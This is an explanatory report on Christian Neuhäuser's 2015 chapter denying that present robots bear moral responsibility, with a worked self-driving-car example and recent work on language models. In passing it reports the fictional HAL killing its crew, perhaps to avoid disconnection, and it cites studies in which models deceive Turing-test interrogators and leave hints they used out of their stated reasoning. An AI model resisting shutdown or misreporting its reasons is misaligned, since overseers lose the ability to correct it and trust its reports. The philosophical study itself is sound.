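# Christian Neuhäuser's "Some Sceptical Remarks Regarding Robot Responsibility and a Way Forward"

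## The 2015 chapter and the question it answers

"Some Sceptical Remarks Regarding Robot Responsibility and a Way Forward" is a September 2015 book chapter by the German philosopher Christian Neuhäuser. It belongs to robot ethics, the branch of applied ethics that studies how people should build and treat robots and whether robots can themselves act rightly or wrongly. Neuhäuser asks whether a robot can bear moral responsibility, meaning whether it can deserve blame or praise for what it does. When a toaster catches fire, people look for a human to blame. The case is less obvious when a robot selects its own course of action. Neuhäuser argues that there is at present no reason to see robots as responsible, though they may still be part of groups that are.

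### From companies to robots

Neuhäuser's work on robots grew out of his work on companies. *Unternehmen als moralische Akteure* ("Companies as Moral Agents"; Neuhäuser 2011), a book based on his doctoral thesis, begins with three cases from the news. In 2005 the head of Deutsche Bank, Josef Ackermann, announced a 17 per cent return for shareholders, a target of 25 per cent and the loss of 6,400 jobs. In 2007 Germans argued publicly over whether the car makers were doing their part to cut carbon dioxide emissions. In 2008 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse gave away 200,000 footballs. Children in Pakistan had allegedly made many of them for about 35 euro cents each.

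All three cases provoke anger, but it is hard to say who or what deserves it. A company is lifeless, and reproaching it can seem as odd as lecturing an animal. But blaming Ackermann alone makes him a scapegoat for what a whole bank did, and at Credit Suisse surely nobody deliberately authorised child labour. Neuhäuser started the project certain that corporate responsibility could only be the shared responsibility of individuals, but he admits in the foreword that he had changed his mind by the end.

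Bleisch (2011), in her review *Unternehmen zur Verantwortung erziehen*, sets out Neuhäuser's reasons for holding companies responsible. Individual managers often lack information, work under constraints that the company imposes and cannot tell which duties are theirs. Expecting one of them to put things right alone would be demanding "moral heroism". One section of the book is titled "Responsibility gaps in companies". The company itself is better placed to act, because it is a legal subject, and when people reproach it in public, it responds. It also has intentions of a kind, which Neuhäuser locates in mission statements, strategies and annual reports. An employee works on the understanding that "the company intends that I do X", which differs from several people intending something together. Neuhäuser does not consider a collective an agent if it lacks an institution's fixed rules.

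Unlike the American philosopher Peter French, who called companies persons in 1979, Neuhäuser reserves the word for beings with dignity and moral rights. Companies can neither feel nor suffer, so it makes no sense to speak of violating their moral rights. But if a company can be responsible without feeling anything, a robot's lack of feeling is not enough to show that it can't be responsible.

In Bleisch's view, Neuhäuser's case for companies is less an argument than an account of what he seems to meet in the real world, and other accounts of the same practice might make as much sense. This worry is more serious with robots. People scold machines too, and an engineer can build a machine that replies, so deciding whether robots are responsible requires a stricter test than whether people reproach them. The comparison with companies can also lead to a more favourable conclusion about machines.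 *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively defends the view that artificial systems, like corporate entities, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible. That view is compatible with Neuhäuser's denial, which concerns the robots of his day.

Neuhäuser published two German essays between the book and the chapter. He had already asked whether companies can take up the moral standpoint, and the title of the earlier essay, "Artificial intelligence and its moral standpoint", suggests the same question about machines. It appeared in *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* (2012), a conference volume on the ethics and law of robots, artificial intelligence and cyborgs. The later essay, "Robots and moral responsibility", appeared in *Robotik im Kontext von Recht und Moral*, a volume in the same series with several lawyers among its contributors. In that volume, its editor, Hilgendorf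 (2014), asked whether existing legal and moral concepts fit dealings between people and machines or whether new ones are necessary.

The 2015 chapter appeared in *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Misselhorn 2015). The volume brought together philosophers who work on collective agency, the capacity of several agents to act as one, and researchers in engineering, robotics and computer science. The two groups had largely ignored each other. According to the publisher's description, the practical aim was to improve the design of "hybrid systems", in which human and artificial agents work together. Neuhäuser's chapter is the seventh of fifteen and the last in the part on human-machine cooperation, after chapters on robots as partners, the uncanny valley (the unease that almost-human figures cause) and assistive technology at work. The next part is about collective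 agency and includes a chapter on whether artificial systems can take part in collective action. This position suits Neuhäuser's argument, which starts with the single robot and ends with the group.

### Agents, patients and kinds of responsibility

A moral agent, as the term is used here, is a being whose actions others can judge morally and whom they can hold responsible for those actions. Some authors don't require responsibility and call a machine a moral agent if others can judge its actions morally. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe moral consideration, whether or not it can act morally. An infant, for example, is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. The philosopher of technology Janina Loh describes moral agents as the bearers of moral duties (Loh 2018) and, in another German overview, moral patients as the bearers of moral rights.

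Neuhäuser's companies have duties but no moral rights, so a moral agent need not be a moral patient. In a note to the 2015 chapter, he gives the general reason that the two statuses may rest on "totally different properties", such as rationality for agents and sentience for patients. Whether a robot can be to blame is then a separate question from whether anyone can wrong it.

The word "responsible" sometimes refers only to causation, as when people say that the sun is responsible for melting candle wax. Loh (2019), in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, treats this use as a metaphor, since the sun cannot explain itself or answer for anything. Responsibility in the full sense has five parts: a person who is responsible, what they are responsible for, an authority they answer to, an addressee they are responsible toward, and the norms that apply. Someone who steals a book is responsible for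 the theft to a judge, toward the book's owner, under the criminal code. If moral norms replace the criminal code, the responsibility is moral, and the authority may be conscience instead of a judge.

Legal and moral responsibility often coincide, but not always. A statute can require the owner of a dangerous thing to pay for the damage it does even when the owner did nothing wrong, and an insurer pays claims without anyone thinking it guilty. In a separate essay on consumers and companies, *Drei Dimensionen der Verantwortung von Konsumenten und Unternehmen*, Neuhäuser draws a related distinction between moral, political and legal responsibility, and uses moral responsibility to argue for reform of the other two.

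When Neuhäuser discusses robots, he uses a demanding moral sense of responsibility. He calls it the merit-based concept of responsibility, because whoever is responsible deserves punishment or reward, and he cites *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An engineer may have good reason to switch off or retrain a faulty robot, but doing so doesn't show that the robot deserved anything.

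As Neuhäuser notes, two conditions on responsibility go back to the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the agent had the action in its power. Aristotle's example of someone who fails it is a person carried off by the wind. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, requires that the agent knew what it was doing. Aristotle mentions a person who mistakes a sharp spear for one with a button on its point. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, at least at first sight.

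### Why learning machines make the question urgent

Neuhäuser ties the practical relevance of his question to the growing autonomy of robots. The best-known argument for why that autonomy matters uses the same pair of conditions and comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is not in the chapter's reference list. Matthias starts from the way people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The user learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control from the maker. If a candle burns down the house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't ordinarily expect candles to explode.

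Sometimes nobody is responsible when something goes wrong, even with a simple machine. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society treats this as an accident and bears the cost. Matthias worries that learning machines make this exception a regular occurrence.

His evidence is a series of programming techniques, each of which reduces the programmer's control. In conventional programming, the programmer writes every line and can find and correct every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its designers can only test it and watch what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to the results, and it keeps learning after it has gone into service.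 Such a system has to make mistakes to improve, so its makers must permit them. Users can't reliably supervise the machine either, because it may have more information than they do or act too fast for them to intervene.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns to walk more efficiently. It learns to gallop to save its battery, gallops through the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Neither had the control or knowledge that responsibility requires, so blaming them would be unjust. This is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

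Matthias's argument is weaker on knowledge than on control. A manufacturer may be unable to predict a particular error and still know that errors will occur, and people often blame one another for exposing third parties to a known risk. In a footnote, Matthias argues that statistical knowledge is not a useful answer, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum is no guarantee against error. In another footnote, he grants that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without adequate warning of its dangers. That concession seems larger than he allows, because it leaves a responsibility gap for the single error but a much smaller one, perhaps none, for the decision to put the machine on the market.

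Matthias treats the gap as a matter of the human side of the relation between people and machines, and he also assumes, without arguing for it, that the machine is unfit for blame. Without that premise, someone could close the gap by blaming the robot. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, supply the missing argument. They write that even a machine with the relevant control and knowledge would not seem to qualify as a moral agent. Philosophers have proposed personhood, autonomy, consciousness, sensitivity to moral reasons and the capacity for emotion as requirements. They disagree about which of these are necessary, but most think that present-day robots fall short. Hakli and Mäkelä add that gathering the humans into a group does not obviously help, since the group may have no more knowledge or control of the machine's decisions than its members do.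 Neuhäuser's chapter bears on both the robot's fitness for blame and the use of groups.

### A car, a pedestrian and four denials

The following accident, invented for this report, can test each of the proposals. A company sells a self-driving car that learned to drive from recorded trips and keeps learning from its owner's routes. Delivery vans park on one street every morning. The car has passed them hundreds of times without incident and has gradually started passing them faster. One morning a pedestrian steps out from between two vans, and the car brakes too late and breaks her leg, even though all its sensors and brakes are working.

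Suppose that the maker, the programmer, the owner and the passenger are all telling the truth. The maker says that the car met all the safety standards and that no test revealed the habit. The programmer says that he wrote the learning procedure, which worked as it should, and never wrote a rule about vans. The owner says that she had the car serviced on time and used it as the manual prescribes. The passenger says that he was reading and had no means of steering or braking.

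The car caused the injury, and a court may well find someone who has to pay for it, but the moral question remains. In Loh's terms, there is an injury to answer for, a pedestrian who is owed the answer, and a norm against endangering people in the street, but nobody to fill the role of the responsible party. The maker's denial is the hardest of the four to accept, because a company that sells a car that keeps learning knows it will sometimes learn the wrong thing. Still, nobody chose or foresaw this particular habit, and only the car "decided" to pass the vans at that speed.

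This account of Neuhäuser's reasoning rests on the chapter's abstract, nine notes and reference list, which Springer makes freely available, and on later authors' use of the chapter; any step beyond these is labelled a reconstruction. Neuhäuser argues that robots at present give us no reason to see them as responsible agents, judged by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's conditions for being a person in the moral sense. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, James Moor, and Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders have each offered a less demanding notion of moral agency that might fit robots better. Neuhäuser thinks these attempts fail, at least for robotics in its current state, because these writers underestimate how practical morality is and how often people who reason competently and in good faith disagree about what it requires. He argues that we can still bring robots into responsible groups without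 treating the robots themselves as moral agents.

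## Dennett's conditions of personhood applied to robots

Neuhäuser takes his test for responsible robots from Dennett's 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood*, which separates two ideas that the word "person" usually combines. In the metaphysical sense, a person is an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent. In the moral sense, a person is accountable and has both rights and responsibilities. When doctors declare a man insane, other people stop holding him accountable but still talk to him much as they would to anyone else.

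Dennett collects six conditions that other philosophers had proposed and argues that a being must meet all of them to be a person in the moral sense. The being must be rational, people must be able to ascribe beliefs and desires to it, and they must take a certain attitude, or "stance", toward it. It must also be able to return that stance, communicate verbally, and be conscious in a special way, which usually means self-conscious. The first three conditions depend on one another. Reciprocity depends on those three, language depends on reciprocity, and self-consciousness depends on language. A robot that fails one condition therefore fails all the later ones, even if it seems to meet them. The verdicts below on the self-driving car that hit the pedestrian are a reconstruction.

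### From chess computers to conversation

Dennett calls anything an intentional system if people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. For example, the best strategy against a good chess computer is to predict its moves from what it "knows" and "wants". Even a potted ivy qualifies at a very low grade, because it "seeks" the light around a corner. Dennett refuses to draw a line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that people merely treat as if they did. He thinks attempts to draw it either demand too much or bring in a later condition, such as the ability to put beliefs into words.

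By this standard, the car meets the conditions of rationality, belief and stance. The driver behind predicts that it will slow down for a cyclist by assuming that it "sees" the cyclist and "wants" to avoid a collision. An investigator could likewise explain the accident by saying that the car "expected" nobody to step out from between the vans. The pedestrian may also shout at the car, but this is irrelevant to the stance condition, which concerns a method of prediction. The ivy also meets these three conditions, so meeting them does little to distinguish the car.

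Returning the stance requires beliefs or desires about someone else's beliefs or desires. It doesn't require kindness, so even an enemy can return it. Dennett discusses a dog that wanted its master's chair, scratched at the front door until he got up to open it, and then ran back to take the chair. The dog seems to have intended its master to believe something false about what it wanted, but if scratching usually brings him to the door, having learned that would be enough to explain what it did. Dennett's rule is to ascribe the least sophisticated mental states that explain the behaviour. New and unrehearsed deception would be better evidence, because its success depends on what the victim believes rather than on how things are.

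The car only appears to meet this condition. If it slows down whenever someone on the kerb looks up from a phone and turns toward the road, it seems to have worked out that the person intends to cross. But a learned link between posture and movement would produce the same braking, and this simpler explanation is enough.

Dennett takes his account of verbal communication from the philosopher Paul Grice. On this account, a speaker who means something intends the audience to respond in some way, to recognise this intention, and to respond partly because they recognise it. If a father leaves the china that his daughter broke where his wife will see it, his wife learns what happened, but he hasn't told her anything, because his plan works even if she never suspects that he had one. The car's spoken warning, "Pedestrian ahead", is similar, since the passenger can respond by looking up without recognising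 any intention behind it. Dennett makes the same point about commands in the programming language Fortran, which work whether or not the machine recognises what the programmer is trying to do, but he doesn't rule out that some computer could meet Grice's conditions.

### Lewis Carroll, Cleverbot and Eugene Goostman

Neuhäuser adds in a note that language must do more than represent something as being the case (have propositional content), because in a sense animal signals do that too. He draws on the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents that thing. "Lewis Carroll" and "Charles Dodgson" refer to the same man, but a speaker who uses both names without knowing this can believe that Carroll wrote *Alice in Wonderland* while denying that Dodgson did.

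The same difference matters on the road. "Obstacle" and "child" may refer to the same thing in front of the car, but a passenger who hears only "obstacle" doesn't know that a child is there. To tell the passenger something as one speaker tells another, the car would have to keep track of how he understands the words, which a system doesn't need to do to label objects. Keeping track of how someone else understands a word requires beliefs about that person's beliefs, which also connects the note to Dennett's order.

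In another note, Neuhäuser mentions the controversy over Cleverbot, a free online chatbot, and remarks that anyone who knows it is a machine can see without much difficulty that it is not human. He adds that another program, Eugene Goostman, "is said to have passed the test". He means the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who exchange text messages with it can't reliably tell it from a human being. Neuhäuser doesn't treat the reported pass as a reason to call the program responsible. On Grice's account, he would need to know more than that it passed, because a program could fool its judges with stock replies and mean nothing by them.

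### Reasons and second-order desires

Dennett draws on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to connect self-consciousness to responsibility. A person who is responsible for an intentional action must have been aware of it under the relevant description. The knowledge condition already requires something like this, but Dennett adds that someone who is aware of what she is doing can say what she is trying to do, and others can then give her reasons to stop. In his view, a being that cannot listen to reason about some matter cannot be responsible for it. He allows for negligence in a note, where he says people can be responsible for things they failed to notice, but only as foreseeable consequences of actions they were aware of. This account of negligence applies much better to the company that knowingly sold a learning car than to the car itself.

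The last part of the account comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argues that persons have desires about their own desires. In particular, they have "second-order volitions", which are wishes that a certain desire be the one that moves them to act. A person might want to crave heroin, just to know what it is like, without wanting to act on the craving. This is a second-order desire but not a volition. A smoker who wants her desire to quit to override her craving has a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls a being with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he counts small children and all nonhuman animals as wantons.

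Dennett puts such volitions last in his order because acting on one requires a person to treat herself as she would treat someone else, with arguments, threats or bribes. She must ask what her motives really are and be able to answer. This kind of self-consciousness is therefore reciprocity and conversation with oneself.

The car fails this condition and is, in Frankfurt's terms, a wanton. It changed its own habits when it learned to pass the vans faster, but reasons did not bring about the change. Dennett says in a note that a dog that strengthens its own desire by purely physical means doesn't meet the condition, and neither would a person who could change a desire only by taking a pill. The car's learning procedure is more like the pill, since the car did not consider whether it ought to be hurrying and its owner could not have talked it out of the habit.

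The test is less decisive than this verdict suggests, for two reasons. First, Dennett denies that the six conditions are jointly sufficient, because they describe an ideal that nobody meets perfectly, and any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. This hardly matters for the car, which is far from the ideal, but it would matter a great deal for a machine that came close. Second, in his own work on companies, Neuhäuser holds them responsible although he denies that they are persons. Why should a robot have to meet the conditions of personhood if a bank does not? A plausible reply, again a reconstruction, is that a bank deliberates through employees who meet the conditions themselves, whereas the car contains nobody who does.

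Neuhäuser also limits his conclusion to robots "at the moment". This leaves open whether later robots could qualify and puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a particular robot already does.

### Could HAL be to blame?

Neuhäuser's reference list also includes a later essay in which Dennett applies these ideas to HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that murders, or seems to murder, most of its spaceship's crew. *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, which first appeared in 1997 as "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?", starts from the legal idea of a guilty mind. A guilty mind requires purposes, beliefs or negligence, but not remorse or any other emotion, so Spock from *Star Trek* could have one.

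Dennett compares HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He thinks Deep Blue deserves the credit for that win, not its designers, because they did not find the winning moves. But Deep Blue cannot be to blame for anything, because nothing it can do on a chessboard is a misdeed. To be morally responsible in the wider world, it would need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. In a draft of the essay, Dennett (1996) cites *Conditions of Personhood* for this requirement. HAL seems to meet it. When something odd happens on the mission, HAL remarks that it has never seen anything quite like it, so it notices that the situation is new as well as reacting to it. The car has Deep Blue's limitations, but its power to hurt people is closer to HAL's.

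Dennett also thinks that a moral agent needs some understanding of human life, and that years of learning in a body are the only practical way for a machine to get it. Engineers could then copy the finished machine thousands of times, and in theory they could skip the learning and write its memories by hand. Dennett holds that a machine made either way would have the same moral standing as one with a real past, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä hold that engineered origins rule out responsibility.

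Much of Dennett's essay is about excuses. HAL might have gone insane, or its training might have been a kind of brainwashing that left it unable to respond to reasons. It might also have acted under duress, since the crew planned to disconnect it and it may not have known that they could reverse this. Dennett finds this last defence promising. But only a being that could have been responsible needs an excuse, so Dennett is treating HAL as a candidate for responsibility. Neuhäuser finds no such candidates among the robots of 2015, which is compatible with Dennett's position because HAL is fictional.

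### Language models and the same six conditions

Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, are a harder case than the car. They do well on the condition about beliefs and desires, even on theories more demanding than Dennett's. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines a range of these theories and concludes that agents built from language models can have beliefs and desires on almost all of them.

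The best evidence on conversation comes from the controlled Turing test in Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. When the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked it 36 per cent of the time when the prompt told it to seem human but gave it no character to play. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. In a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 was picked 59 per cent of the time.

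Interrogators knew that one of the two was a machine and still chose wrongly, so Neuhäuser's remark about Cleverbot no longer holds for chatbots in general. It is less clear how the result bears on Dennett's conditions. As Jones and Bergen point out, the test measures how well a machine matches people's idea of a human being, and far more interrogators made small talk than tested reasoning. Still, the models kept up a deception through unscripted questions, which is evidence for reciprocity of a kind the dog could not provide. The researchers gave the models the aim of deceiving, but a human actor also works from instructions. Results are more mixed on direct tests of whether models can track other people's beliefs. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports that the best models beat humans on some of these tests but that their scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

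A Turing test does not show whether a machine knows its own reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested for this knowledge by giving GPT-4o and a smaller version of it new preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as "Macbeth", who was buying a flat. For each character they drew five random weights, one for each feature of the options, such as ceiling height, and trained the models on 50 choices that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training data. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

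The weights the models reported correlated with the weights that guided their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The untrained versions scored 0.10 and about zero, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. After practice at reporting accurately, the trained models reached 0.74 and 0.75 on characters they had not practised on. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting.

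This bears on self-consciousness, because a being that cannot say what motivates it cannot argue with itself about its motives. But the models did not judge their preferences or try to change them. The researchers chose and changed the preferences, so the study did not test for second-order volitions. When Ward reviewed the field in January 2025, he knew of no work that had tested AI systems for this kind of self-reflection.

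Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted patterns of activity representing a concept, such as "dust", into Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it never reported an injection in 100 runs without one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could succeed by detecting that something is unusual, without representing its own state. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, though the researchers could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

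How much this objection matters depends on the condition. For reciprocity, Dennett does not require any inner representation of a higher-order belief, and he is willing to ascribe such a belief to a bird that feigns a broken wing to protect its nest. Self-consciousness is the exception, because it requires actual episodes of conscious thought, "a dialogue with oneself". What happens inside the model therefore matters for this condition, and none of these experiments tests for consciousness.

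A carmaker could now put a language model in the car and let the passenger ask why it passed the vans so fast. The car might reply that it had done so hundreds of times without trouble. This counts as giving a reason only if the reply comes from whatever set the speed, and there is reason to doubt that it would. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. People also give confident explanations that turn out to be wrong, so we shouldn't require perfect accuracy from a car. But the passenger should at least be able to object that someone might step out, and the car should slow down the next morning because it accepted the objection.

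## Three weaker accounts of moral agency and Neuhäuser's objections

If present robots do not meet Dennett's conditions, one response is to set weaker ones. Neuhäuser considers three proposals that do so. None requires a machine to deserve blame, which limits the force of his objection.

### Wallach and Allen's two scales

The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen start from an engineering problem. Designers can make a simple machine safe by working out in advance every situation it will meet, but a machine whose behaviour they can no longer predict has to assess its own options. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) grant that a machine that causes harm in ignorance may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire. Because this is little comfort to the people it hurts, the three want machines that act "as if they were moral agents", though they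 leave open whether any machine really is one.

Wallach and Allen grade machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral values. Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022) illustrates the scales with examples. A hammer has neither quality. A child safety lock has some sensitivity, because its designers had children in mind, but no autonomy. Wallach and Allen call this "operational morality", since the designers did all the moral thinking. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, has a lot of sensitivity and little autonomy. Both have "functional morality", the capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges.

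The self-driving car belongs near the autopilot. It drives unaided, and it brakes for people because its makers wanted it to. It fits less well with the description in Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), *Consciousness and Ethics*, where a functionally moral system can evaluate whether the actions open to it are safe, appropriate and acceptable to society. The car may have estimated whether it would hit anything it could see, but it never compared the few seconds it saved with the danger to someone hidden from it.

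A higher grade would not make the car responsible either. In a talk based on *Moral Machines*, his book with Allen, Wallach (2010) points out that a fine punishes an agent only if it has property rights, and pain punishes an agent only if it can feel pain. Readers who think machines will never meet such conditions can still accept the book's main argument. Wallach and Allen compare moral machines to chess programs, which win tournaments without getting the credit. Dennett, who credits Deep Blue with its win over Kasparov, would reject the comparison.

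### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Neuhäuser cites a 2006 article by the American philosopher James Moor, who restates its classification of four kinds of ethical agent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad effects, even a watch that helps its owner keep appointments. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like the device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in various situations, decide what to do, and find a reasonable solution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do.

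The car had an ethical impact when it broke the pedestrian's leg, and its emergency brake makes it an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit one, it would have had to recognise and resolve a conflict between the passenger's time and the safety of pedestrians. Moor allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. A car that adapted a general rule about hidden pedestrians to vans, hedges and parked buses would be somewhere in between.

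Moor recommends explicit agents as the goal of robot ethics and thinks they don't need consciousness or free will. He again argues by analogy with chess. A chess program has neither, but it plays well because it gets the relevant information and processes it properly.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor suggests that people could hold a robot "causally responsible" for what it did and then repair or reprogram it. A robot only has to cause something to be responsible for it in this sense, just as the sun is responsible for melted wax. People could therefore retrain a car that hit a pedestrian, but the pedestrian still wouldn't know whom to blame.

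### Floridi and Sanders on morality without a mind

The most radical of the three accounts comes from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleague J.W. Sanders. They define an agent as something that is interactive (a stimulus can change its state), autonomous (its state can also change without a stimulus), and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether something has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe.

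Whether the car counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is described. Suppose an observer records only what a passenger can see, such as speed, braking and distance from the vans. At this level the car is an agent, because it reacts to cyclists, sets off again after a pause without any visible prompt, and over the months changes how it behaves on the same street. A programmer who describes the car by its learning procedure sees a single rule that adjusts the settings slightly with each trip. The rule itself never changes, so at the programmer's level the car isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

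Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the features under observation. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. Suppose the threshold requires a car passing a parked van to be able to stop within 6 metres. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour and about 14 metres from 50. If the car's speed crept up from 30 to 50 over time, it would count as evil the first time it passed a van too fast to stop within 6 metres, possibly months before it hurt anybody.

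Floridi and Sanders can call a car evil even though nobody can blame it, because they separate an agent's morality from its responsibility. In their view, an agent can be accountable, as the source of a good or bad action, without the mental states that responsibility requires. They accept that animals and organisations can be moral agents on the same terms.

### The argument from reasonable disagreement

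Neuhäuser objects that all three accounts underestimate how much morality is a practical matter and how much reasonable people disagree about it. The premises below reconstruct his argument from the chapter's abstract and his note on Misselhorn.

1. Morality is practical. It guides what people do to one another, and they have to be able to justify their actions to those affected.
2. People who reason competently and in good faith disagree about which moral reasons count and how much.
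3. A moral agent must therefore be able to deliberate about the moral worth of its own reasons.
4. Robots, at least at present, cannot do this.
5. So robots are not moral agents, even in a weakened sense.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose one resident of the street with the vans thinks that cars should pass them at walking pace, since no delay is worth a broken leg. Her neighbour thinks that slowing all traffic to a crawl also harms people, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. Neither is being stupid or selfish. If the maker settles on 30 kilometres an hour, the car will act as a moderate person might, but it won't have considered either resident's case. In Neuhäuser's words, an agent that cannot deliberate acts "only for reasons that happen to be in line with morality".

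This is also a good reply to the chess analogy. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, so a program can succeed without having to evaluate whether checkmate is worth achieving, but the two residents disagree about what counts as success.

It is less clear that the three accounts overlook disagreement. Allen and colleagues write that "considerable disagreement exists about moral matters" and that designers will need help from several fields to build machines that accommodate it. Moor thinks that because people disagree, the best test of a robot's competence is whether it can justify its decisions persuasively, not whether they match ours. Neuhäuser's objection must therefore be that the accounts treat disagreement as a problem for designers and examiners, whereas he thinks the agent itself has to be able to deal with it.

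Misselhorn (2019), in *Roboterethik*, illustrates the difference with a prototype of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner that has an ethics module for taking the lives of insects into account. It also has an optional "kill button" for spiders, because people disagree about spiders and the designers left the decision to the owner. The robot can spare a ladybird, but it can't consider whether a spider deserves the same treatment, as only the owner can do that.

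### Small children, animals and Misselhorn's reply

Catrin Misselhorn, who edited the volume containing Neuhäuser's chapter, rejects the third premise. According to Neuhäuser, she held in 2013 that acting for moral reasons is enough for moral agency, so small children and animals that act out of sympathy qualify, and robots could too. Neuhäuser thinks this ignores reasonable disagreement. For example, a toddler who gives his biscuit to a crying friend is being kind, but the same sympathy might lead him to give her his sister's biscuit, and he can't yet ask whether sympathy is a good guide in that case.

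Misselhorn's later work explains how a robot could act for a reason. On a view that goes back to David Hume, a reason combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", such as a desire or a judgement that something would be good. Misselhorn argues that a machine can have states that play the same role without being conscious. She calls these states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If they lead the machine to a moral decision, it is a "functional moral agent". But she argues that functional moral agents are not responsible, because responsibility requires free will and intentionality.

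So Misselhorn and Neuhäuser agree that robots are not to blame, and much of their remaining dispute is over the word "agent". Her usage has the advantage of distinguishing the toddler's act from a sneeze. The advantage of his is that people won't hear a robot called a moral agent and conclude that its maker is not responsible. Misselhorn recognises that risk too, and warns that talk of "artificial morality" can lead people to accept machines more than they should.

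In another note, Neuhäuser responds to Floridi and Sanders's claim that being a moral agent must have some connection with being a moral patient. They compare an agent that is never a patient to Aristotle's God, who affects the world but cannot be affected by it. Neuhäuser thinks the two statuses may rest on different properties, and he sees no difficulty in such an agent. The two sides seem to mean different things by "patient". Floridi and Sanders define a patient as anything that others can act upon "for good or evil", which covers almost any agent in the world. If a patient is instead someone to whom others owe consideration, an unfeeling but rational machine could be an agent without being a patient.

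### How far does the objection reach?

Floridi and Sanders, Moor, and Wallach and Allen could all accept most of Neuhäuser's conclusion without changing their accounts, since none of them said that the car was responsible. His argument works against someone who adopts one of these accounts and then tries to blame the car, but that person is adding a claim that the account doesn't include.

Disagreement does cause trouble for Floridi and Sanders earlier, when somebody has to choose the threshold. The 6 metres in the example above was arbitrary, and the two residents would choose different numbers. A car can meet a threshold and still act in a way that a reasonable person condemns. Under their definition, the car is then good only relative to that number. That may be all an engineer needs, but it doesn't give the pedestrian a reason for choosing 6 metres.

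A harder problem for Neuhäuser is that many people never question their morals. Wallach and colleagues review psychological research suggesting that much moral behaviour comes from unconscious judgements and that deliberation is less common than people tend to assume. If moral agency required actual deliberation, we would have to say, absurdly, that a man who keeps his promises because his parents taught him to, and has never thought about it since, is not a moral agent.

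Neuhäuser's wording suggests a solution, because he says agents need "to be able to" deal with disagreement. The man has this ability even if he has never used it. If a friend asks why he would keep a promise that is about to hurt someone, he can think about it and may change his mind. On this reading, the objection rules out the car as a moral agent but not the man. I doubt this settles every case, because people differ in how well they can deal with disagreement. In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh argues that communication, autonomy and judgement all come in degrees, so responsibility does too. Premise 3 would then need a minimum level, and any particular level would be hard to justify.

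A machine might be designed to meet the condition by weighing rival moral views. A car, for example, could store both residents' positions, give each a weight and set its speed accordingly. This would improve on a single rule, but the same problem arises with the weights, because somebody chose them and the car cannot assess whether they are right.

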